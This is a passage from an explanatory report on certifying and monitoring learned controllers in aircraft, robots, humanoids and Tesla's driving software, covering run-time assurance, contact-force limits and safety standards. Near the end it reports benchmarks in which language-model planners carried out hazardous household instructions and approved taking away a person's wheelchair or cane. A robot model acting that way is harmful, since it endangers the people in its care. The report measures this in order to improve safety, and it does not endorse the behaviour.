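The agency is developing formal rules separately. Its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, sets out general guidance on trustworthy AI in line with EU requirements for high-risk systems (Avionics and Testing Innovations, *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*). A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply that framework to particular areas of aviation (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2026).

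The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly writing a more detailed standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying machine learning in aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., August 2026) still called the standard forthcoming.

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center also tested a way to meet some of EASA's objectives. They trained networks on simplified tables for horizontal and vertical advice, then compared each network with its table at every point. Wherever the two disagreed, they stored the correct answer in a small extra table, which the system checks before it uses the network. This combination, called a Safety Net, matches the original table at every listed point even if the network is poor, though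 a worse network needs a bigger extra table.

The networks gave the correct horizontal advice at 99.65 percent of points and the correct vertical advice at 97.77 percent. With the corrections, the two systems took up about 5 MB and 223 MB, small enough for current avionics. But the tables used were much smaller than the real ones. The horizontal version has about 54,000 states per part and one fixed speed for both aircraft, while the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states per part.

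The guarantee also covers only the listed points. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest point, and some points are 5,000 feet apart, so it would treat an intruder at 27,400 feet as if it were at 25,000. The guarantee is also only that the Safety Net agrees with the table, so if the table's advice leads to a collision, the Safety Net's advice will too. A developer would still have to analyse the closed loop, as Bak and Tran did.

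Researchers have shown that conventional assurance can cover machine learning up to Level C for some functions, such as reading runway signs. Christensen and colleagues consider standard verification and validation insufficient above that level. They cite a review that found no single method adequate at every level, because formal proof, limits on the system's design and run-time monitors each meet only some of the requirements.

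## A fighter aircraft flown by learned agents

The US Air Force already flies uncertified learned controllers, relying on run-time monitors and pilots to catch their mistakes. Its main aircraft for testing them is the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. The Air Force Test Pilot School operates it at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

### From simulation to close manoeuvres

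The learned controllers, which the Air Force calls agents, came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA. They learned close-range air combat in billions of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Early agents won all five of their simulated fights against human pilots. But Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that developers had not yet trained them to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. An agent can turn more tightly if it ignores the strength of the wings, so those wins were poor evidence that it could safely fly a real aircraft.

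Agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports some differences between the live flights and the simulated results. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software by September 2023. *Air & Space Forces Magazine* instead counts 21 flights before the close manoeuvres began.

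The agents flew those manoeuvres against a human-piloted F-16 over two weeks in September 2023. They flew defensively at first, then made nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of the other aircraft at 1,200 miles per hour. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the two aircraft were just over a second apart.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A, monitoring it and switching between agents. They could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during these manoeuvres. The Air Force and DARPA have not published how often the agents won.

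Even if the pilots did not have to take over on any of the 21 flights, the true takeover rate could still be as high as about one flight in seven, at 95 percent confidence. The team also changed nearly 5,000 lines of software per flight on average, so the flights did not all test the same system.

Besides its pilots, the X-62A has a system of "safety trips" as a safeguard. The system was first proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. Kohler reports that the pilots did not use their own switch, but does not give the number of automatic trips. That number would be more informative, as it would be for a chemical plant's shutdown system.

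### Test flights in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin on Have Remy, a project to train agents to evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that the agents learned in simplified, randomised simulations before flying the X-62A. Randomising a simulator makes it harder for an agent to rely on any one of the simulator's inaccuracies. One participant described a flight as "extremely nauseating", and nausea is a safety concern when the backup controller is a person.

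In April 2026 an agent steered the X-62A towards a T-38 training jet using live data from an infrared sensor. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agent completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. Earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data. With live data, a sensor error could affect the flight path directly. A parallel project tested safety rules meant to keep agents within limits set by their operators, but Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* gives no results for those rules.

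By July 2026 an agent was also flying a converted standard F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. DARPA (2026) says that the conversion left the jet's core software unchanged and that the pilot can take back control with a switch. The announcement does not mention automatic trips like the X-62A's. Without them, safety would depend much more on how quickly the pilot noticed a problem.

### How run-time assurance works

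Run-time assurance is a way to use a controller that nobody has been able to verify. A monitor checks every command, typically many times a second, while there is still time to recover.

1. The unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft will be after carrying out that command. From there, it simulates a recovery by the backup controller.
3. If the simulated recovery stays within every limit, the command goes to the flight controls.
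4. If it does not, the monitor rejects the command and the backup controller takes over.

The backup can still recover at that point because the monitor checked the recovery before it accepted the previous command. The same reasoning applies at every step, so an aircraft that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, as long as the predictions are accurate.

This is the basis of the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin et al., 2026) describes its parts as a high-performance learned controller, a monitor, a verified safe controller and a mechanism for switching between the two controllers. The safe controller can be much simpler than the learned one because it only has to keep the aircraft flying safely.

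Some fighters already have a monitor like this for human pilots. The automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts the flight path over the terrain, and if that path would hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Flying into the ground is the leading cause of F-16 fatalities, partly because hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness.

### How high the monitor has to switch

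Suppose an agent has put the aircraft in a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s. The backup manoeuvre is a 5 g pull-up with the wings already level, and it takes half a second to begin. The aircraft is losing 200 × sin 30° = 100 metres of height per second, so it drops 50 metres before the pull-up begins.

It then follows an approximately circular path. Gravity cancels about 1 g of the 5 g pull, which leaves 4 g to bend the path upwards:

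radius = speed² ÷ (4 × 9.81) = 40,000 ÷ 39.24 ≈ 1,019 m

height lost in the pull-up = radius × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m

The recovery therefore uses 50 + 137 = 187 metres, or about 190. A more exact calculation, in which the effect of gravity varies with the dive angle, gives 184 metres.

The monitor has to switch higher than this. If the terrain map and altitude reading could together be wrong by 50 metres, the switching height must be 50 metres greater. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the aircraft can descend another 10 metres between checks. The switching height is then 187 + 50 + 10 = 247 metres above the ground.

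At that height the aircraft is about 2.5 seconds from impact, but it uses up the 60 metres of margin in only 0.6 seconds. A safety pilot who waited to see whether the agent would pull up would probably react too late.

The height needed changes quickly with the inputs, which are again invented for illustration.

| Case | Height used before margins |
|---|---|
| The dive above | 187 m |
| Only 3 g available for the pull-up | 323 m |
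| Speed of 300 m/s | 382 m |
| Two extra seconds to roll the wings level | 387 m |
| Dive of 60 degrees | 596 m |

A single fixed switching height would therefore either be too low for steep dives or interrupt a lot of safe flying, so the monitor has to recalculate the height continually.

### Control barrier functions

A monitor that waits until the last moment and then pulls 5 g is hard on the people inside. A control barrier function allows it to intervene earlier and more gently. The function, h, measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of the states it can recover from. For the dive, h can be the spare height, meaning the height above the ground minus the current switching height. The aircraft can recover while h is at least zero, and every command must satisfy

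rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α sets how quickly the aircraft may use up its spare height. With α = 0.5 per second and 200 metres to spare, h may fall at no more than 100 metres per second. With 20 metres to spare, the limit is 10 metres per second, and with none to spare, h may not fall at all.

The steady dive uses up spare height at 100 metres per second, so the monitor begins to intervene 200 metres above the switching height, or about 450 metres above the ground. It usually chooses the permitted command closest to the one the agent proposed. The agent can still turn or climb freely, since neither brings the aircraft closer to the ground.

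The guarantee holds only if the aircraft can always carry out some command that satisfies the inequality. Spare height works as h because it already allows for the pull-up. During the pull-up, the aircraft's height and the height it still needs fall at the same rate, so h stays constant. Plain height would not work, because an aircraft in a dive 20 metres above the ground cannot immediately slow its descent to the required 10 metres per second.

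The X-62A has flown with a variation on this method. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system called Guardrails in five flights in September 2024. It simulates a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn, and takes the smallest safety margin along the predicted path as h. To save computation, it then blends two commands instead of solving for the closest permitted one:

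command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β × h)

λ rises from almost zero far from the limit, where the pilot has full control, to 1 at the limit, where only the backup command counts. If β is 0.01 per metre and 100 metres remain, λ is about 0.37. A pilot command of 1 g and a backup command of 5 g would then produce about 2.5 g.

Pilots tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force, and Guardrails completed all 14 tests. It kept the aircraft above a floor of 18,700 feet and out of a prohibited area, even when the pilot was rolling hard towards that area. The floor was high enough that a failure would not have endangered the aircraft.

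The tests also exposed weaknesses. G-forces exceeded their limits by fractions of a g because the real flight controls responded in a more complicated way than the model assumed. The aircraft bobbed up and down when a pilot kept pushing towards the floor, and it lost speed rapidly in some tests. The model treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind and changes in airspeed.

In these flights, guardrails supervised human pilots, not learned agents. An earlier study, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a similar monitor supervising a network trained by reinforcement learning. The network flew a detailed model of the X-62A, and the monitor commanded a turn away from another aircraft. However, the network only had to hold a steady altitude, heading and speed, which is much easier to supervise than air combat.

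### Can the controller change freely?

If the monitor can stop any dangerous command, engineers should be able to replace the controller without repeating the safety assessment. The X-62A team worked largely on this basis. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the safety trips let the team update agents and fly them again within hours. The trip system stayed the same when the Air Force upgraded the aircraft for machine learning in 2022.

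The argument is often put in terms of coverage, the share of hazardous situations in which the monitor prevents an accident:

accident rate = rate of hazardous situations × (1 − coverage)

A monitor's coverage depends on the controller as well as the monitor, because different controllers cause different kinds of hazards and a monitor handles some kinds better than others. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, therefore call it an illusory solution to measure coverage once and then multiply it by the hazard rate of each new controller.

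The invented numbers below show how a better controller can make the whole system less safe. The monitor prevents 95 percent of accidents in easy situations and 20 percent in hard ones.

| Per 1,000 hours | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Easy situations | 100 | 10 |
| Hard situations | 10 | 20 |
| Accidents without the monitor | 110 | 30 |
| Coverage | 88% | 45% |
| Accidents with the monitor | 13 | 16.5 |

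Lower coverage alone does no harm. If the new controller had kept the hard situations at 10, coverage would still have fallen, to about 58 percent, but so would accidents, to 8.5. Training becomes dangerous when it makes some hard situations more common, and an overall crash rate measured without the monitor may not show this.

Terrosi and colleagues looked for the effect in a simulated car. They saved a driving network at five stages of its training and paired each version with the same monitor, which used laser measurements to trigger emergency braking. They tested every version in 2,400 scenarios, then replayed the crashes to see which ones the monitor could prevent.

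In heavy vehicle traffic, the fifth version without the monitor crashed 26 percent less often than the second, at 0.51 crashes per kilometre instead of 0.69. But the monitor's coverage fell from 75 to 60 percent, so with the monitor the fifth version crashed 18 percent more often than the second. An assessor who reused the second version's coverage would have underestimated the fifth version's crash rate with the monitor by 39 percent, averaged over all traffic conditions.

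These cars crashed every few kilometres, and the researchers do not expect their numbers to apply to real vehicles. The monitor made every version safer, although the experiment did not account for crashes caused by unnecessary braking. Still, one example is enough to show that coverage cannot safely be assumed constant. The researchers conclude that engineers must test the controller and monitor together after every change.

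Run-time assurance is a partial answer. The proof behind Guardrails holds for any source of commands, under some mild mathematical conditions. If the model is accurate and the backup works, the monitor prevents every violation of the limits it covers, however the controller changes. The car's monitor had no such guarantee, because it could miss an obstacle or brake too late.

But a new controller can take the aircraft into conditions where the model is wrong. Suppose an aircraft can just reach 5 g at 200 m/s. The g-force its wings can produce falls with the square of speed, so at 120 m/s it can reach only 1.8 g. In a 30-degree dive at that speed, a monitor that still assumed 5 g would allow about 80 metres for recovery, but the aircraft would need more than 250. The mistake might never matter with an agent that stays fast, but it could destroy the aircraft if a later version learned to slow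 down for tighter turns.

The monitor's designers could fix this error by including airspeed in the model. To find others, they would need to compare each new agent's speeds, angles and manoeuvres with those used to validate the monitor. An updated agent that stays within the tested range could fly again within hours. If it had learned to fly much more slowly, the designers would first need to recheck the monitor and its backup.

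## Robot arms and humanoids working near people

Most robot arms can stop where they are, which gives them a safe state that an aircraft lacks. Whether stopping protects people depends on how close they are and, for a two-legged robot, on whether it can stand without power.

A company might train one policy to pick up objects and put them away, then run it on an arm behind a fence, an arm that shares a bench with a worker, and a humanoid in a home.

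| | Arm behind a fence | Arm at a shared bench | Humanoid in a home |
|---|---|---|---|
| People within reach | None while the gate is shut | A trained adult | Anyone, including small children |
| Main protection | Fence and gate switch | Stopping in time, or limits on contact force | No settled method |
| When the power goes off | Brakes hold the arm | Brakes hold the arm, perhaps with a hand under it | The robot may fall |
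| Main safety standard | ISO 10218 | ISO 10218 | ISO 13482, for service robots |

### From an instruction to a motor current

The policy in all three cases is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cups away" and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the web, then train it on recordings of people operating robots remotely.

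The network sends its commands to faster control loops. In Helix, a model for humanoids that Figure AI described in 2025, a large network interprets the scene seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller one turns the result into joint movements 200 times a second. Joint controllers then compare each joint's position with its target, often about 1,000 times a second, and adjust the motor current. Many models also output a short sequence of movements at a time. If an arm moving at 1 m/s follows half a second of commands it has already received, it travels 50 cm before the model can respond to a hand that has just reached in.

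The safety functions are therefore separate from the model. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists the usual ones for an arm without a fence as monitoring of force or torque, speed, and position. A safety controller reads the joint sensors and stops the motors when a value passes its limit, whatever the model has commanded. The controller normally has two channels, so a single fault cannot disable it. It has to meet performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and nobody has shown that a vision-language-action model is that dependable.

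The settings of these functions also need protection. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, requires checksums and safeguards against unauthorised changes (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*). A company can then update the robot's learned policy every week without the force limit changing unnoticed.

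### Who gets hurt behind the fence

When a robot works behind a fence, the quality of its policy hardly affects safety until somebody goes inside. Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health counted 41 robot-related deaths in US workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Stationary robots accounted for 83 percent of them. In most cases the robot struck the person while moving under its own power, often during maintenance.

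Sanders and colleagues found 77 robot accidents in the severe injury reports that US employers filed between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or broke bones, and mobile robots mostly broke legs. The count does not give an accident rate per hour worked near a robot, and most of these machines presumably repeated fixed programs.

A learned policy could make maintenance more dangerous because a technician may not be able to predict where the arm will go next, as they could with a fixed program they know. The long-standing remedy is to lock off the power before anyone enters the work area. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition extends the list of tasks an assessor must consider from 10 to 22, now covering commissioning through disposal.

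### Stopping before contact

When a person and a robot share a bench with no fence, the methods for protecting the person come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. It described four: a guarded stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated most of that specification. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety firm, lists only the last three methods as types of collaboration in the new edition. That edition covers the guarded stop through a safety function called monitored standstill.

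In a guarded stop, the robot halts before the worker enters its space and stays powered while the safety controller checks that it does not move. Hand guiding lets the worker lead the arm directly. Speed and separation monitoring allows the robot to keep working as long as it could still stop before the two meet:

separation distance = person's travel + robot's travel before braking + braking distance + allowance for sensor error

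If a worker walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 1 m/s, and the arm needs 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to brake, the worker covers 0.64 m before the arm stops. The arm covers 0.10 m before braking and 0.15 m while braking. With 0.20 m added for sensor error, the separation needed is 1.09 m. (The walking speed is a standard assumption, and the other inputs are invented.) The calculation holds for any policy, as long as the arm never exceeds the assumed speed or lifts a load heavy enough to lengthen its braking distance.

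Many benches are less than a metre deep, so this arm would stand still for much of the day. Force limiting avoids that by allowing contact at low speed, but *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) points out that most versions keep the robot slow even when the person is far away. The two methods can be combined. The robot in *Safe physical HRI* (2019) slowed to 0.42 m/s when a person came within 0.73 m, and stopped if it got close to the person's head.

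### How fast may a robot touch someone?

The contact limit comes from a simple model of a collision, which Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive step by step. A robot with effective mass m_R hits a body part with effective mass m_H, and the flesh between them acts as a spring of stiffness k. The spring is most compressed when both masses move at the same speed. At that moment it has stored

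energy = ½ × μ × v², where μ = m_R × m_H ÷ (m_R + m_H)

Here v is the speed at impact and μ is called the reduced mass. A spring that pushes back with force F stores F² ÷ 2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within F:

v = F ÷ √(μk)

According to a table in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023), the specification assumes that the chest has a stiffness of 25 N/mm (25,000 N/m) and an effective mass of 40 kg. DGUV gives a force limit of 140 N if the chest is trapped and 280 N if the person can recoil. Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition did not change the contact limits.

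If the robot's effective mass is 10 kg, the reduced mass is 10 × 40 ÷ 50 = 8 kg, and

v = 280 ÷ √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s

At that speed the chest compresses by about 11 mm and absorbs 1.6 joules. With an effective robot mass of 60 kg, the reduced mass is 24 kg and the limit falls to 0.36 m/s. Adding more mass makes little difference to the first impact, since the limit never drops below 0.28 m/s however heavy the robot is. But a heavy robot still has most of its energy after the impact and can knock the person over, which the formula does not cover.

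| Contact | Force limit | Effective robot mass | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 10 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| Chest, free to recoil | 280 N | 60 kg | 0.36 m/s |
| Hand, free to recoil | 280 N | 10 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand, trapped against the bench | 140 N | 10 kg | 0.16 m/s |
| Forehead | 130 N | 10 kg | 0.19 m/s |

The speed limit falls by a factor of more than eight when a hand is trapped. The hand cannot move away, so μ becomes the robot's whole effective mass, and the lower force limit applies. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) calculates speed limits of 0.16 m/s for a KUKA arm and 0.13 m/s for a heavier arm from Universal Robots.

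Both speeds are below 0.25 m/s, the speed at which a late draft of the new edition treated any contact as safe, according to *A General Safety Framework*. At 0.25 m/s the heavier arm would press a trapped hand with about 265 N. DGUV accepts a brief peak of that size, but only if the force then falls to 140 N or less. Cutting the power may not lower the force that far, because the brakes can lock the arm with the hand still underneath. DGUV therefore requires a way for trapped people to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the brakes.

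### What the numbers are based on

The limits mark the onset of pain or minor injury. The pressure limits come from tests in Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 adults and recorded the pressure at which pain began. DGUV explains that the limits are the third quartile of the results, so about three-quarters of the subjects already felt pain at that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even minor injuries. ISO puts the figures in an annex labelled informative, but Hartmann and colleagues note that the main text now requires integrators, the firms that install robots, to measure contact forces and pressures.

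A robot must stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. On the breastbone, the pressure limit for a brief impact is 240 N per square centimetre, so a 10 kg robot that makes contact over 1 cm² may move at no more than 0.54 m/s. Under DGUV's rules, the permitted speed rises in proportion to the contact area only up to about 1.2 cm², where the force reaches its 280 N limit. Zanella and colleagues' suggestion that doubling the contact area allows double the speed therefore doesn't hold beyond that point. If the gripper holds a screwdriver whose tip covers 0.1 cm², the permitted speed drops to about 0.05 m/s.

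Roberta Nelson Shea of Universal Robots raised the same problem in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, asking whether a weak robot would be acceptable if it was handling a knife. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a whole application, including its tools and workpieces, can be collaborative. An application is harder to assess when its policy can pick up anything, because the possible workpieces can't all be listed.

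A learned policy also undermines the usual collision measurements, because it may take a different path every time. DGUV expects the integrator to plan the robot's path, measure a few likely collisions along it, and repeat the measurements after the program changes. With a learned policy, the integrator has to assume the worst contact that the safety controller would permit anywhere in the workspace. The integrator can't rely on the policy's tendency to move gently near people, because DGUV counts only limits that are safety functions.

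The arm's effective mass also depends on its posture, but the specification estimates it as half the mass of the moving parts plus the full mass of the load. Zanella and colleagues report that this estimate is usually too high, which makes the arm slower than necessary, but that in some postures it is too low and permits unsafe speeds. Engineers can avoid those postures when they plan a path by hand, but with a learned policy they would have to forbid those postures or calculate the effective mass continuously.

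Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes the arm yield as if it were lighter, so that it can be allowed to move faster. The speed limit would depend on that controller working correctly, so an assessor would have to treat the controller as a safety function.

### When switching off makes a robot fall

None of these calculations was made for a walking machine. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group at the engineering society IEEE, lists the average humanoid as 163 cm tall and 66 kg. If the calculation includes the robot's whole mass when it walks into someone's chest, the formula allows a speed of about 0.35 m/s, a quarter of a normal walking pace. At 1 m/s, the force would be about 790 N, nearly three times the limit.

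A fall is worse. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. If we model the average humanoid as a stiff, uniform pole leaning by 5 degrees when its motors lose power, it reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds and its head lands at almost 7 m/s. The fall releases about 530 joules, more than 300 times the energy that the chest limit allows a collision to store in the body. A real robot would probably fold at the knees and hit less hard, and a person might absorb only part of the energy. But Prather and Keller warn that a failing robot could trap a toddler or an elderly person, and nearly all current models have hard shells.

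An emergency stop can't simply cut power to a robot that has to balance, because the robot would fall. Instead, the robot can stand still with its motors powered, or crouch before cutting power. Both methods need a working balance controller and battery. They can handle a fault in the manipulation policy, because the balance controller can keep working without input from that policy. If the balance controller or the battery fails, the remaining options are to keep people away or to build the robot so that it collapses gently. A wide, heavy wheeled base avoids most of the problem, but it can't climb stairs.

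Industrial standards did not cover this hazard. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. Novanta, a component supplier in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year schedule. By June 2026 the standard had reached committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text (ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*). DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. If ISO keeps to its schedule, it will publish the standard in mid-2028.

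The standard will still not apply in homes, because it covers workplaces that keep the public out. ISO 10218 has the same restriction, and its contact limits assume working adults. A child has a smaller body and a head at the height of a humanoid's hands. ISO 13482 covers home robots, and a revised edition was in the final approval phase in mid-2026 (ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*).

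China may act sooner and with more legal force. Its industry ministry opened a consultation in December 2026 on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The standards have not been written, so the technical limits do not exist yet.

### The dispute at Figure AI

Published research does little to help judge the safety of a particular humanoid. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while few addressed standards. Companies usually keep the findings of their own impact tests private.

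In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California. He alleged that he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleged that Figure weakened a safety plan it had shown to investors and dismissed him days after his most detailed complaints. Figure said that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his allegations were false.

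These are one side's claims in an employment dispute, and they do not establish how often the robots malfunction. The claim about strength is physically plausible, since a robot needs powerful motors to lift its own weight on its legs. Even an arm can easily exceed the limits. If an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg hits a forehead at 2 m/s, the contact formula gives about 1,100 N, more than eight times the limit of 130 N, though the formula is only a rough guide at such forces. An assessor would need Figure's impact measurements and the speed and force limits that its safety controller enforces, which matter more than whether a particular robot has already hurt someone.

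The question has become more pressing now that Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, is promising robots that can work for hours in homes they have never seen (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Leader spotlight*, 2026).

### Instructions that are dangerous without a collision

A robot can stay within every force limit and still pour boiling water near a child or mix bleach with an acidic cleaner. To avoid this, it has to detect the danger from the instruction or the scene, and there is no simple substitute for the learned model in doing so.

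Several groups have tested whether models recognise dangerous actions or refuse hazardous instructions. For the ASIMOV benchmark, Google DeepMind researchers (2025) generated dangerous situations from robot camera images and hospital injury reports, then asked models which actions were undesirable. The best-performing model, which was given a written list of rules, agreed with human judgement 84.3 percent of the time. SafeAgentBench, released in December 2024 and later revised, tests whether planners carry out or refuse instructions in 750 simulated household tasks. The most cautious planner refused only about 10 percent of the hazardous tasks that were described in detail.

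Researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon University (2025) asked general-purpose language models to judge commands for a robot. Every model approved a command to take away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or a cane.

The three results are not directly comparable. Answering a question about a picture is easier than noticing a hazard halfway through a task, which may be why the first score is so much higher. All three tests used models that developers have since replaced, and current ones probably do better. None of the tests measured how often a physical robot hurts someone, but they show that a model can do a household task competently without reliably recognising when the task is dangerous.

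Even with a much better score, the model could not serve as a safety function. If it misjudged one hazardous request in 1,000 and a million homes each made one such request a month, it would make about 1,000 mistakes a month. Refusals are still worth training because they reduce how often other safeguards have to intervene. In a factory, those safeguards would be a fence or a force limit, but neither protects people from boiling water in a kitchen.

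Fixed limits can address some household hazards. A manufacturer could build a gripper too weak to lift a full kettle, or keep the robot out of the kitchen with the same position monitoring that protects a worker's head at the bench. But each limit also prevents the robot from doing a chore the owner may have bought it for.

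## Tesla's driving software with and without a driver

The maker of a household robot can make it safer by weakening its grip or keeping it out of the kitchen, but a car has to travel at dangerous speeds to be useful. Tesla's main safeguard for its learned driving software has been the person in the driver's seat. In September 2026, the company also began carrying passengers in a car with no steering wheel or pedals.

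The core of the software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), is a neural network that learned to imitate good human driving, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for European regulators. It observes the road through eight cameras. Tesla's driving software runs in three settings:

- **FSD (Supervised)** drives customers' cars on motorways and city streets. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it throughout. It had about 1.5 million paying users in mid-2026, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).
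- **The Model Y robotaxi** carries passengers in an ordinary Tesla model. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) describes its launch in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with about a dozen cars and a human safety monitor in each. Unsupervised rides began in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), and Tesla counted seven metropolitan areas with a robotaxi service by its next quarterly report.
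- **The Cybercab** has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It entered commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), a filing by the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It could not yet use highways, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, describes what that meant for one passenger.

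Little is publicly known about how closely the versions match. Tesla's head of AI said in October 2026 that customers' cars would receive version 15 of FSD and could start joining the robotaxi fleet around the second quarter of 2027. *Tesla* (Schock, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, later suggested that trials might begin in December. These plans suggest that Tesla wants to use one line of software both with and without a driver. However, about 4 million cars have an older chip with an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*, so they may never run the same networks. Even if the software were identical, the risk would be different without someone in the car who could correct it.

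### Rating a steering error

Carmakers assess that difference with ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. For each hazard that a malfunction could cause, analysts grade three things:

- severity, from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries)
- exposure, from E1 (the situation is very rare) to E4 (it takes up more than a tenth of driving time)
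- controllability, from C1 (at least 99 percent of people could avoid the harm) through C2 (at least 90 percent) to C3 (fewer than that).

The grades determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to the strictest, D. The standard lists the level for each combination of grades, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. At 6 or below, ordinary quality management is enough. The table rates a steering error in three settings, using illustrative grades that are not Tesla's own.

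| Setting | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public road, driver supervising | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |
| Public road, nobody to correct the error | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| Slow vehicle in a closed yard | S1 | E4 | C1 | No special requirement |

Removing the driver raises the rating from C to D. The usual target for random hardware faults then tightens from one dangerous failure in 10 million hours to one in 100 million.

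The C2 grade assumes that at least nine drivers in ten would notice the error and correct it in time. If months of smooth driving lead people to look at their phones, the true grade may be C3, in which case the supervised car, too, needs ASIL D. NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) whether 15 public statements implied more automation than the cars have. One was Musk's reply to a user who asked about texting while driving: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

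Tesla addresses driver inattention with a monitoring system that checks the driver through a cabin camera, gives escalating warnings and finally brings the car to a controlled stop. Tesla reports that only 2.5 percent of FSD's lane changes in North America had a warning from this system in the preceding seven seconds. That figure excludes any distraction the system failed to detect when it occurred.

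Stopping on a motorway is also risky. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two deaths in crashes where a Tesla stood still in a live lane with driver assistance engaged. Outsiders cannot tell why the cars had stopped because Tesla redacted the reasons. Drivers can cause harm too. In June 2026, a driver in Katy, Texas, manually overrode FSD before the car left the road and hit a house, according to a preliminary account by the US accident investigation agency, NTSB (*Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence*, 2026).

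### Hazards that arise without a fault

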